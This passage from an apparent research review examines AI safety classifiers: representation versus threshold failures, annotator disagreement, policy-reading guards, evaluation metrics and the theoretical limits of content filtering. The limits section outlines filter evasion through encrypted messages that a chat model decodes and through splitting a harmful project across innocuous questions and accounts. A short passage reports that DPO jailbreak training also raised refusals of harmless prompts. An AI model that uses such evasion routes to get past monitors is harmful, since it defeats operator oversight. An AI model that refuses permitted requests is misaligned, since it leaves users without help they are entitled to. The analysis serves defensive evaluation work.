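| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| Cohere multilingual v3.0 | 64.2 | 56.4 |
| Cohere v4.0 | 61.1 | 3.8 |
| BGE-M3 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic v2.0 | 44.6 | 41.7 |

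(The paper has a sixth row, for a Qwen model, but three of its scores are identical to Cohere v3.0's, which looks like a copying error.)

The labels are the same in every row, so the 43-point range on Singlish must come from the embeddings. A developer who had tried only Arctic might have concluded that the task needed far more labels, when a different embedding model would have solved most of the problem.

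The Tamil column is harder to interpret. The training data contained no Tamil-only texts, so the classifier had to apply what it had learned from Singlish and English. Its score of 3.8 means that it missed nearly all the harmful texts. Tan and colleagues don't report AUROC, so the cause could be either a representation failure or a misplaced threshold.

They did try adding Tamil examples, by having GPT-4o-mini translate the Singlish ones. It made things much worse:

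| Training data | F1 on the same Tamil test |
|---|---|
| Singlish and some English | 66.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 |
| Singlish, with machine-translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 |
| Machine-translated Tamil only | 21.2 |

After reading some of the translations, the team suspected that the model had lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context, which would have left wrong labels in the training data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of good Tamil examples. The team plans to look for some.

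Elsewhere, training on real Singaporean comments gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets and 81.5 for both together. Other classifiers did better on the Tamil test, including Llama Guard 4, which scored 73.0. Their policies and training differ, but it would make sense to try another base model before teaching this one Tamil.

### Model size and pretraining text

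A larger model may represent distinctions that a smaller one misses. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained a separate linear probe for each subject and language, with 500 labels per subject and 200 per language. These are the F1 scores for two models from the same family:

| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
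| Finance | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.745 | 0.749 |
| German | 0.780 | 0.835 |
| Hindi | 0.747 | 0.771 |
| Russian | 0.703 | 0.761 |
| Arabic | 0.695 | 0.750 |

Tripling the size helped in all four languages but barely improved detection of implicit hate, which expresses hostility without obvious slurs. If half the texts in that test are hateful, flagging every text would score 0.667, so 0.749 is not much better.

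The models may not represent implicit hate well, or a linear probe trained on 500 labels may be unable to find the representation. The paper's causal test doesn't settle which explanation is right. Ermellino and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from the hidden states and checked whether the same probe's classification changed. Subtracting enough of that direction will lower the probe's score below its threshold, whether or not the language model uses that direction for anything.

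Model size made less difference to SIREN, which had hundreds of thousands of labels, mostly for more familiar kinds of harm. Its average F1 rose only from 85.6 on the smallest Qwen model to 86.7 on a Qwen model more than six times as large.

A model forms most of its representations during pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. The OLMo checkpoints that Maruyama and Pace studied can't show which texts are responsible, because they all come from one model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) pretrained small OLMo models on mixtures with different amounts of toxic material, and found that increasing the amount of toxic text made the linear representation of toxicity less entangled with other features. Models trained on more of this text produced more toxic output by default, but were easier to make less toxic by adjusting their hidden states.

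If this also holds for classifiers, filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data could make a model safer to talk to but a worse base for a guard. This is an inference from a study of what models write. Testing it would require fine-tuning guards from the filtered and unfiltered models and comparing their recall.

### Can fine-tuning build a new representation?

Fine-tuning changes the layers that produce the hidden states, so in principle it can create a distinction that wasn't there before. A better score afterwards doesn't prove that it did, because the labels may only have taught the guard to use information it already had. Telling the two apart requires probing the model before and after fine-tuning.

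Jiao and colleagues came close to doing this when they trained SIREN on the hidden states of two guards as well as on the general-purpose models behind them:

| General-purpose model | SIREN on that model | SIREN on the guard | The guard's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 87.1 | 77.0 |

Fine-tuning the general models into guards raised SIREN's score on their hidden states by less than a point. Llama Guard's own verdicts scored 10 points lower than SIREN did using the same guard's hidden states. This looks like an action failure in a real guard, though part of the gap must come from SIREN's prior exposure to the datasets. The general models already handled these mostly familiar harms well, so fine-tuning may have had little to add.

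Singlish is a better test because some models handled it badly. In an early trial, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 31,000 Singlish sentences. Llama Guard 3's F1 rose from 55.2 to 89.8, but it may mainly have learned Singapore's policy. The result for the Arctic embedding model is stronger evidence. It scored 67.3 after fine-tuning, but only 44.6 when the team froze it and trained just the classifier on top. The policy can't explain this gap, because both versions were trained on local labels.

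The training sets for the two Arctic versions weren't identical, but the new data probably explains only a small part of Arctic's 23-point gain, since OpenAI's frozen embeddings scored 85.8 with the trial data and 88.1 with the final data. Fine-tuning seems to have improved the representation itself. The improved Arctic model still scored well below OpenAI's embeddings, which the team hadn't fine-tuned.

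Those 31,000 sentences are about 500 times as many as the 64 examples (32 per class) that recalibrated chat models in a new language. The ratio isn't a general rule, because Tan and colleagues didn't test how few sentences would have been enough, and Sangfor's guard learned about gambling from 2,740 examples.

A cleaner comparison of data needs comes from a different task, making a chat model resist jailbreaks. Guan and colleagues gave the same carefully filtered preference pairs to DPO, which changes the model's weights, and to a steering method called Flow, which leaves the weights alone and learns how to shift the hidden states. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-1.5B was:

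| Filtered pairs | Flow | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 200 | 27.4% | 33.5% |
| 1,000 | 26.3% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.9% | 12.8% |
| 5,406 | 25.6% | 0.3% |

Flow got most of its benefit from the first 200 pairs and then stopped improving. DPO had almost no effect with 200 pairs but stopped nearly every attack with 5,406. This fits the idea that adjusting an existing representation takes hundreds of examples and changing the model takes thousands. But DPO may only have made the model more likely to refuse, since it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 47.6% to 69.2%, so the result isn't evidence of a new representation.

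The quality of the pairs mattered as well as their number. After DPO training on 63,094 unfiltered pairs, 9.9% of the attacks still succeeded, so a developer with a limited budget might do better to check examples than to collect more.

Developers can also supply correct answers with written-out reasoning for concepts that a guard never gets right, as the DT-Guard team did. The team saw only a small gain, which doesn't show that the guard learned a new concept.

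A convincing experiment would start with a kind of harm that probes can't detect in a model, even with plenty of labels and at several layers, perhaps implicit hate in Tamil. The researchers would fine-tune copies of the model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples, leaving out insults against certain groups, and then train new probes on each copy. If AUROC also rose for the groups they had left out, the model would have learned something general. If it rose only for the groups in the training data, the model would have learned those examples, or at best to recognise insults against those groups.

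### Which remedy for which diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The scores rank prompts well, but the threshold is in the wrong place | Choose a new threshold with a few dozen labelled examples | Good for probes on chat models, from Aziz and colleagues; less direct for guards |
| The hidden states separate the prompts, but the verdict doesn't | Add a probe or retrain the last layer | Good on fixed tests, from Cunningham and colleagues; weaker against attackers who target the probe |
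| A probe works on short prompts but fails on long ones | Use a probe that looks for short harmful passages, and train it on varied inputs | Fairly good: Kramár and colleagues tested this for cyberattacks, and it informed Gemini's probes |
| The developer can't read the hidden states of the model that writes the replies | Use a separate guard | Good, from Guan and colleagues |
| One model separates the prompts badly and another does it well | Switch to the better model | Strong for Singlish, from Tan and colleagues |
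| Every model tried does badly in a language | Collect authentic text in that language and check any translations | Moderate: real local text helped with Singlish, and machine translation did harm in Tamil |
| Probes fail on a subtle harm, even with many labels | Try a larger model, or one with more relevant pretraining text | Weak: size helped with languages but not with implicit hate, and the pretraining evidence concerns toxic writing |
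| No available model represents the distinction | Fine-tune the whole model on thousands of checked examples, perhaps with reasoning | Weak: Arctic's gain on Singlish is suggestive, and the comparison of data needs comes from jailbreak resistance |

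## Which disagreements can no set of labels settle?

A new base model or an added probe can help a guard reach the correct label, but people don't always agree on what the correct label is. Developers often call any such disagreement label noise, but the term covers three problems that need different remedies.

Some disagreements between annotators come from carelessness, as when an annotator in a hurry marks "How do I get limescale off a kettle?" as "unsafe". Others are differences in judgment. Two people can read the same joke about a nationality carefully, understand the rule against hateful content, and still differ on whether the joke is hateful. Disagreements can also come from a gap in the policy. If the policy prohibits "offensive language" and a teacher quotes a slur to explain it, annotators have to guess whether the rule covers quotation.

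Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They recommend better training and quality checks to reduce mistakes, clearer wording to fill gaps, and deliberation about how to include different views where people really disagree.

Only careless mistakes disappear with more annotators. Suppose each annotator has a 10% chance of misjudging the limescale question, and 60% of all possible annotators would call the joke unsafe:

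| Annotators | Limescale: majority label is wrong | Joke: majority label is "unsafe" | People who find the joke acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 65% | 40% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 75% | 40% |
| 101 | practically never | 98% | 40% |

With 101 annotators, the label for the joke is stable, but people disagree about it as much as before. For the quoted slur, adding annotators only shows how people tend to guess. Adding a sentence about quotation to the guidelines would settle the label, but writing it may require choosing between values, so there is no sharp distinction between a gap in the guidelines and a real disagreement.

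As with votes by several language models, extra annotators correct mistakes only if those mistakes are independent.

Correcting labelling mistakes helps a little. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), replacing the labels on a set of WildGuard's prompts with new human labels raised a classifier's F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, but individual borderline prompts stayed ambiguous.

### What a six-to-four vote leaves out

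If six of ten annotators call the joke unsafe, the majority label is "unsafe", the same as if all ten had agreed. Training on that label pushes the classifier's p(unsafe) towards 1.

Training on the vote itself, as the Bielik Guard team did, gives a target of 0.6, and the loss becomes

−0.6 × log p(unsafe) − 0.4 × log p(safe)

If 60% of annotators label an example unsafe, the cross-entropy loss against that soft label is lowest, at 0.673, when the classifier's p(unsafe) is also 0.6. A classifier that gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.984, so training lowers its score, whereas training on the majority label would have raised it further. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for using soft labels generally, because a classifier already outputs probabilities and can match the annotators' uncertainty.

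Even a fraction doesn't show who voted which way. If the vote were reversed, only four of the ten annotators would object, and those four might be the only ones of the nationality in the joke. The majority label would then be "safe", although every annotator of that nationality found the joke harmful. The soft label of 0.4 would be better, but it would be the same whichever four annotators objected.

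Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three annotators each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

The annotators had also marked the words that justified their choice, which helps check for carelessness. For each pair of annotators who chose different labels on these posts, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had marked by the number that either had marked. This ratio was above one half for 58% of pairs, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. These annotators seem to have noticed the same content but set different thresholds for calling it hateful. The overlap doesn't rule out careless clicks,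 since a short post with one slur has little else to mark.

A classifier trained on the majority labels was right on 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Training on soft labels gave almost identical accuracy, but it made the classifier less confident in its errors at the border between hateful and offensive (average confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.65). This is useful if a person reviews the uncertain cases.

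Muhumuza and colleagues take the low accuracy on disputed posts as evidence that training can't recover what the majority vote discarded. But they count the majority label as the correct answer, which limits how high any model can score. If 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive, and three annotators split two to one on it, the majority label is "hateful" only 60% of the time (0.432 against 0.288). Even a model that predicted the 60/40 split perfectly would therefore match the majority label on only 60% of these disputed posts.

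Soft labels can also cause new errors. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' views on contested comments but further away on unanimous ones. The models were also poor at identifying contested comments, with an AUROC only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than a word-frequency baseline's.

### Who disagrees, and by how much

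*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure disagreement about chatbot safety. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, across age and ethnic groups, and had each of them judge the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and someone trying to provoke it. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with the usual three to five. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

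Safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened.

Oesterling and colleagues used DICES to look for the reasons behind such differences. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted that person's "unsafe" labels, then compared the list with one fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but they marked it unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot did something the policy didn't clearly cover, either changing the subject instead of refusing or asking a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic.

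The raters in these examples were all stricter than the experts, so the examples can't explain the much larger group of conversations in which the crowd was more lenient. The analysis also seems to include all 123 raters, so some of the misunderstandings may come from the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded.

Raters' judgements of some conversations differed by age and education. In one, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that the effect of race, gender or age on a rater's judgement can depend on the other two.

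Across whole datasets, the average differences between groups are mostly small. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied generated images, not text, with 637 raters in 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. They estimated the probability that a rater from one group would give a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference:

| Comparison | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
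|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z higher than Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

Raters in narrower groups sometimes had more in common. By the paper's measure, Black raters from Gen Z agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with outsiders, compared with about 1.1 times for Black raters as a whole.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from an ordinal regression, so it probably refers to the odds of a higher rating. Age, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, political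 ideology was only weakly linked to how often raters chose "hate speech" (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1).

People within the same group disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. A developer who trained one guard on women's labels and another on men's would still have most of the original disagreement in each dataset. A small average difference between groups can hide a large difference over one kind of text, such as jokes about a particular group, so it is no reason to ignore who the annotators are.

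Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding rules from under-represented groups to the rules that predict the majority's labels. This would catch content that a minority finds harmful. But the added rules can only make a text count as unsafe, so a minority that considers a text acceptable, perhaps because it uses the same words about itself, would have no influence.

Replacing people with language models doesn't produce agreement either. The same team had five models label replies about drugs and weapons, and any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies.

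### RA-DPO and the option not to answer

If some cases have no agreed answer, a classifier could pass them to a person. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) tried this for sexism in social-media posts. Their main dataset has 6,920 posts in English and Spanish, each with six annotators' votes.

RA-DPO turns each training post into a preference pair, with the majority verdict preferred to the opposite one. It leaves the DPO loss unchanged but gives a pair two copies in the training data if at least five of the six annotators agreed. At test time, it computes a reliability score for each post:

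R = α × confidence + β × agreement + γ × (1 − uncertainty)

Confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to its verdict. Agreement is the share of annotators who chose the majority label. Uncertainty is calculated from a separate model's token probabilities. The classifier returns a verdict only when R is above a threshold.

For RA-DPO on GPT-4o, the fitted weights were α = 0.146 for confidence, β = 0.827 for annotator agreement and γ = 0.027 for uncertainty. If two posts each have a confidence of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.5, a post on which all six annotators agreed has an R of 0.98, while one on which they split three to three has an R of 0.57. The annotators' votes therefore almost entirely determine which posts get a verdict.

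Without abstention, the extra copies made little difference. F1 was 0.826 for RA-DPO, 0.821 for standard DPO and 0.820 for ordinary supervised training. This is a statistical tie, which isn't surprising when there are only two possible verdicts. Training on the 30% of pairs with the highest reliability also gave 0.821, but in every comparison the team made, random subsets did about as well as selected subsets of the same size. Training only on three-to-three splits lowered F1 to 0.653, below the untrained model's 0.724.

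The differences grow when the classifier answers only the half of the test posts with the highest scores:

| How the posts are ranked | Accuracy, RA-DPO | Accuracy, supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| R, using the annotators' real votes | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| R, using agreement predicted from the text | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| The classifier's confidence alone | 87.9% | 95.1% |

The top row's result can't be achieved in real use, because new posts don't come with six votes. If they did, the operator could use the majority label. Without votes, ordinary supervised training with the classifier's own confidence gives the best result, and RA-DPO is more than six points behind. On two smaller open models, confidence alone also ranked RA-DPO's answers better than the full score did.

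Abstention raised accuracy for every method, but it also moves much of the work to people. RA-DPO abstained on 59% to 66% of the posts in each category of sexism.

### One text under two policies

A text can have two correct labels if two operators have different rules. Consider the comment "People from the coast are lazy":

| Policy | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Prohibits any demeaning generalisation about where people come from | unsafe |
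| Prohibits only calls for violence against a group | safe |

Two operators' policies can require opposite labels for the same comment. If a developer merges their data and leaves out the policies, the classifier receives the comment once with each label. Its best prediction is 0.5, and more copies with the same split of labels wouldn't change that. If each example includes its policy, the two inputs differ and the classifier can learn both labels.

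One response to this problem is Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application (Qwen, 2025). Annotators produced few such labels, so Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the guard, created them automatically.

It split the training data in half. On each half, it trained some models with extra safe examples and some with extra unsafe ones, which made them more permissive or stricter. These models then labelled the other half, and wherever the permissive and strict verdicts conflicted, the label became "controversial". (The technical report says that extra safe examples make a model permissive, but then describes the strict models as the ones trained on them. One of the two must be a slip.)

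The label therefore marks texts near the models' decision boundary, which doesn't quite match its definition. If both models confidently classify the comment about the coast as unsafe, it stays "unsafe" however much operators disagree. Like DT-Guard's "Borderline" label, this label can also be applied to texts that are merely hard for the models to interpret.

Still, the third verdict exposes real differences between policies. These are F1 scores for the largest Qwen3Guard on four sets of English prompts:

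| Test set | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.6 |

No single setting suits all four. The team's published average of 90.0 over seven sets uses whichever setting did better on each one. With one fixed setting, the average is 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard. An operator with labelled examples of its own policy can choose the right setting in advance. But there are still only two levels of strictness, and its rules may differ from another operator's in dozens of ways.

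### CoPE reads the policy

Guards such as Llama Guard read a policy at run time, which allows finer changes, but a guard trained mostly on one policy can learn what usually counts as harmful and make little use of the policy it is given. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to prevent this by training a model on the same texts with opposite labels under contradictory policies.

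They began with a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. They then wrote four variants of each policy, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made several small changes to each version, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. This gave those subjects 15 to 25 policies each, and every policy had its own labels for the same texts. A model that ignores the policy will get many of those labels wrong, whatever values it learned in training.

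The method works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear wording, the team had a language model paraphrase a policy, and a labelling tool built on GPT-4 then labelled the texts under both versions. Where the labels differed, people reviewed the texts and clarified the policy. The team repeated this process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. Suppose one version prohibits "attacks on a group" and the other "hostility towards a group", and the tool flags the comment about the coast only under the second. The team would then have to decide whether an insult counts as an attack. But if the tool misapplied both versions in the same way, the labels would match and people would not review the texts.

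The finished model has 9 billion parameters and outputs a single token, 0 or 1. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested it on texts and policy variants that they had kept out of training:

| Test | CoPE's F1 | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, the team's own data | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech, the team's own data | 90% | 75% |
| Self-harm, the team's own data | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment, the team's own data | 73% | 30% |
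| Hate speech, outside data (Ethos) | 84% | 84% |

CoPE's lead on hate speech disappeared on data from outside the project, where Llama Guard 3 also reached 83%. The team's own tests use policies in the format that CoPE trained on, which probably helped it.

These scores don't directly show that CoPE follows the policy. A better test would use only texts whose correct label changes between two policies, and count how often a model gets both labels right. A model that ignored the policy would get half the single verdicts right but never both for the same text. The paper also doesn't compare CoPE with the same base model trained without contradictory examples, so it doesn't show how much the contradictions help.

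Like CoPE, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the operator's policy, but it writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. CoPE gives a label without reasons, in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. The written reasoning lets a moderator see which rule the model cited, which would help with an appeal, although that reasoning may not be what produced the verdict. Chakrabarti and colleagues list gpt-oss-safeguard among comparable systems but report no scores for it, so their paper doesn't show which of the two follows a policy more faithfully.

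Neither model can determine what the policy ought to be. The team that trained CoPE also deliberately avoided the hardest disagreements by leaving out policies that careful readers would apply differently, and criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true.

### Identical words from a nurse and an abuser

A nurse planning a patient's care and a man who means to drug his partner could both type, "How much of this sedative keeps an adult asleep for eight hours?" The policy might clearly allow an answer to the nurse but not to the man, and every annotator who knew the facts might agree. But a classifier that receives only the question can't tell the two apart, because the words don't reveal the writer's intention.

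Suppose that 30% of the people who send this exact sentence mean harm. Let q be the probability that the classifier flags it. Because every copy is the same, q is the same for the nurse and the abuser. The classifier makes an error when it passes a harmful copy or flags a harmless one:

error = 0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.7 × q = 0.3 + 0.4q

The error is lowest at q = 0, where the classifier never flags the sentence and is wrong 30% of the time. Flagging every copy gives an error of 70%, and flagging half of them at random gives 50%. More generally, if a share η of identical inputs is harmful, the lowest possible error is the smaller of η and 1 − η. Averaging this over all inputs gives the Bayes error, which no classifier using the same inputs can beat.

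More labels improve the estimate of η but leave the minimum error at 30%. The estimate's standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 labelled copies and about 0.5 with 10,000. A probe can't help either, because identical inputs give a model identical hidden states. The input lacks the information that the model would need to represent, so this error is neither a representation failure nor an action failure.

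The lowest error rate may not be the best goal. If missing an abuser does ten times as much damage as turning away a nurse, passing all 100 copies does 30 × 10 = 300 units of damage and flagging them all does 70. The operator should then flag the sentence, even though most flags will be wrong. At this ten-to-one ratio, flagging does less damage whenever η is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Reducing the error itself takes extra information. Suppose the operator can check whether an account belongs to a clinic, and that 65 of the 70 harmless copies but only 2 of the 30 harmful ones come from such accounts. Allowing those accounts and flagging the rest produces 5 false alarms and 2 misses, so the error falls from 30% to 7%. Adding "I am a nurse" to the question would help much less, because an abuser can type that too.

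An operator could also rewrite the policy to prohibit the sentence regardless of who sends it. The correct label would then depend only on the words, and a classifier could reach zero error. The nurses would still get no answer, but nobody would count that as a mistake. A low error rate under such a policy doesn't show that the system treats people well.

### Can any filter be complete?

The sedative example shows a limit of filters that lack information. Some theorists go further and argue that no content filter can stop everything harmful while allowing everything else.

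One argument comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a rule forbids programs that delete a user's files. Anyone can add an instruction to any program P that deletes the files once P finishes. The combined program breaks the rule only if P eventually stops. If a filter always classified such programs correctly, we could use it to determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

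The proof assumes that programs can be any length and run for any amount of time, and that the filter must always give the right answer. A real filter can limit length and running time, or block every program it can't verify. It would then catch every harmful program but also block some harmless ones, so a useful filter is still possible even though a perfect one isn't. The proof also has little bearing on threats or insults, whose harm doesn't depend on running a program.

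Another argument uses encryption. Suppose a user and a chat model share a secret list of random numbers and shift each letter of a message along the alphabet by the next number. Shifts of 3, 8 and 2 turn "GAS" into "JIU", but shifts of 16, 4 and 20 also turn "TEA" into "JIU". If every list of shifts is equally likely, the coded text reveals nothing about the message except its length. For messages of equal length, a filter without the list can't achieve an AUROC above 0.5.

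This requires the user and the model to share the list without the filter having access to it. Other versions send the key openly but lock it in a puzzle that the chat model has enough computing power to solve and the filter doesn't. They also need a chat model that can decode the message accurately and will comply with it. The operator can respond by blocking text that the filter can't decode, but this would also block some harmless files and codes. A probe on the chat model might also detect the request after the model decodes it, though an attacker could try to evade the probe.

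A user can also divide a harmful project into questions that are each acceptable. Someone who wants to poison a flatmate might ask about cleaning products on Monday, ventilation on Wednesday and the symptoms of gas exposure on Friday. Parents, builders and nurses ask the same things, so a filter that checks each question separately has no basis for blocking any of them. This assumes that the filter doesn't use earlier questions and that the user knows what to ask and how to combine the answers. An operator that examines an account's whole history can catch some of these projects, but a careful user can spread the questions over several accounts.

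Chakrabarti and colleagues also cite an informal argument about scale, a 2019 essay by Mike Masnick whose title calls moderation at scale "impossible to do well". He argues that people disagree about what should stay up, so any decision will leave somebody dissatisfied. He also argues that a system that is right 99.9% of the time still makes a million mistakes in a billion decisions. Better classifiers can reduce that number, but they can't make people agree on which decisions were mistakes.

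## How are these classifiers evaluated, and how far can the scores be trusted?

The estimate of a million mistakes in a billion decisions requires a known error rate. Testers measure that rate by running a classifier on labelled texts and counting its mistakes. The result depends on which texts they chose, who labelled them, and whether the classifier was trained on them.

### Precision when harm is rare

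Precision is the share of flags that are correct. A guard can get high precision by flagging only a few blatant cases, so *TRACE* recommends interpreting it together with recall. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, while the simple average would be 0.55.

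Precision also depends on how common harmful texts are. Take a guard with 90% recall and a 4.3% false positive rate, and give it the same 1,000 harmful prompts twice, mixed with different numbers of harmless ones:

| | Balanced benchmark | Imagined real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| False flags | 43 | 42,957 |
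| Precision | 95% | 2% |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The guard makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both columns. The benchmark contains so few harmless prompts that wrongly flagging them barely affects the guard's score.

Improving recall to catch all 1,000 harmful prompts would raise precision on the traffic only from 2.1% to 2.3%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the same 47% precision for a deepfake defence that lets through 99.9% of legitimate interactions when one in 1,000 interactions is an attack. It recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, because operators rarely know the true one.

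Three Polish guards show how much this can change a ranking. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, a report on a Polish classifier from the company Billennium, cite precision figures that Wróbel and colleagues had published for 3,000 real user prompts. They then ran the same family of guards on PolyGuard-PL, a test set in which 43.7% of the prompts are harmful:

| Guard | Precision on real user prompts | F1 on PolyGuard-PL |
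|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard | 77.7% | 0.475 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 31.6% | 0.816 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 11.4% | 0.766 |

Bielik Guard is the best guard on real traffic but the worst on the benchmark, partly because it flags few prompts. This helps when harm is rare, but nearly half the benchmark's prompts are harmful. The comparison on real traffic also didn't measure recall, so Bielik Guard may have missed many harmful prompts there too.

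### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Operators who can tolerate few false alarms need to know how much harm a guard catches within that limit. The tester sets the threshold so that only 1% of harmless prompts, for example, score above it, then measures recall, the share of harmful prompts that score above it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which concerns detectors for instructions hidden in a model's input, reports recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% for this reason. AUROC can't replace this measure because a guard can have high AUROC and low recall, as ShieldGemma did.

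Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless text. In a test with 250 harmless prompts, a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.4%. With 10,000 harmless prompts, a classifier with a true rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 false alarms, but chance alone could make that 5 or 18.

Fixing the false positive rate also makes comparisons fairer, because a classifier could otherwise look better just by flagging more. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors that read chat models' hidden states with the models' own refusals. Refusals have no adjustable threshold, so they set each monitor to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read the last token before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%.

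Górski and colleagues found that a misleading comparison had made their own classifier, Baszta, look better than Bielik Guard. On a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts, Baszta with tuned thresholds had an F1 score, averaged over five harm categories, of 0.699, against 0.619 for Bielik Guard at its default threshold. When they tuned both, Bielik Guard led by 0.782 to 0.712, though one category had only four examples and the difference was well within the margin of error.

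A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless texts were tested. According to *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged an average of 0.06% of queries from five collections of mostly maths, coding and general questions. Using the same thresholds, Baszta flagged 5.5% of safe text from its own validation data but 85.5% of the "neutral" posts in BAN-PL, a Polish social-media dataset. Those posts contain a lot of swearing that moderators had left up, which Baszta is designed to detect.

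### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often texts violate the policy. For example, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 should be violations. Calibration matters when an operator uses the scores to decide which texts a person should review.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups texts with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its share of violations. Suppose 60 texts have an average score of 0.95 but only 80% are violations, and another 40 have an average score of 0.05 but 10% are violations. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and their average, weighted by the number of texts in each group, gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each text's score and its label, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

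*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guards tended to be overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence, and even WildGuard, one of the better-calibrated guards, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%.

An early version of Baszta scored texts about self-harm too low on unfamiliar prompts. Their average score was 0.81 on validation data but 0.27 on the 520 harmful prompts. The classifier still usually ranked self-harm texts above others in that set, with an AUROC of 0.94, but a threshold of 0.5 would have missed many of them.

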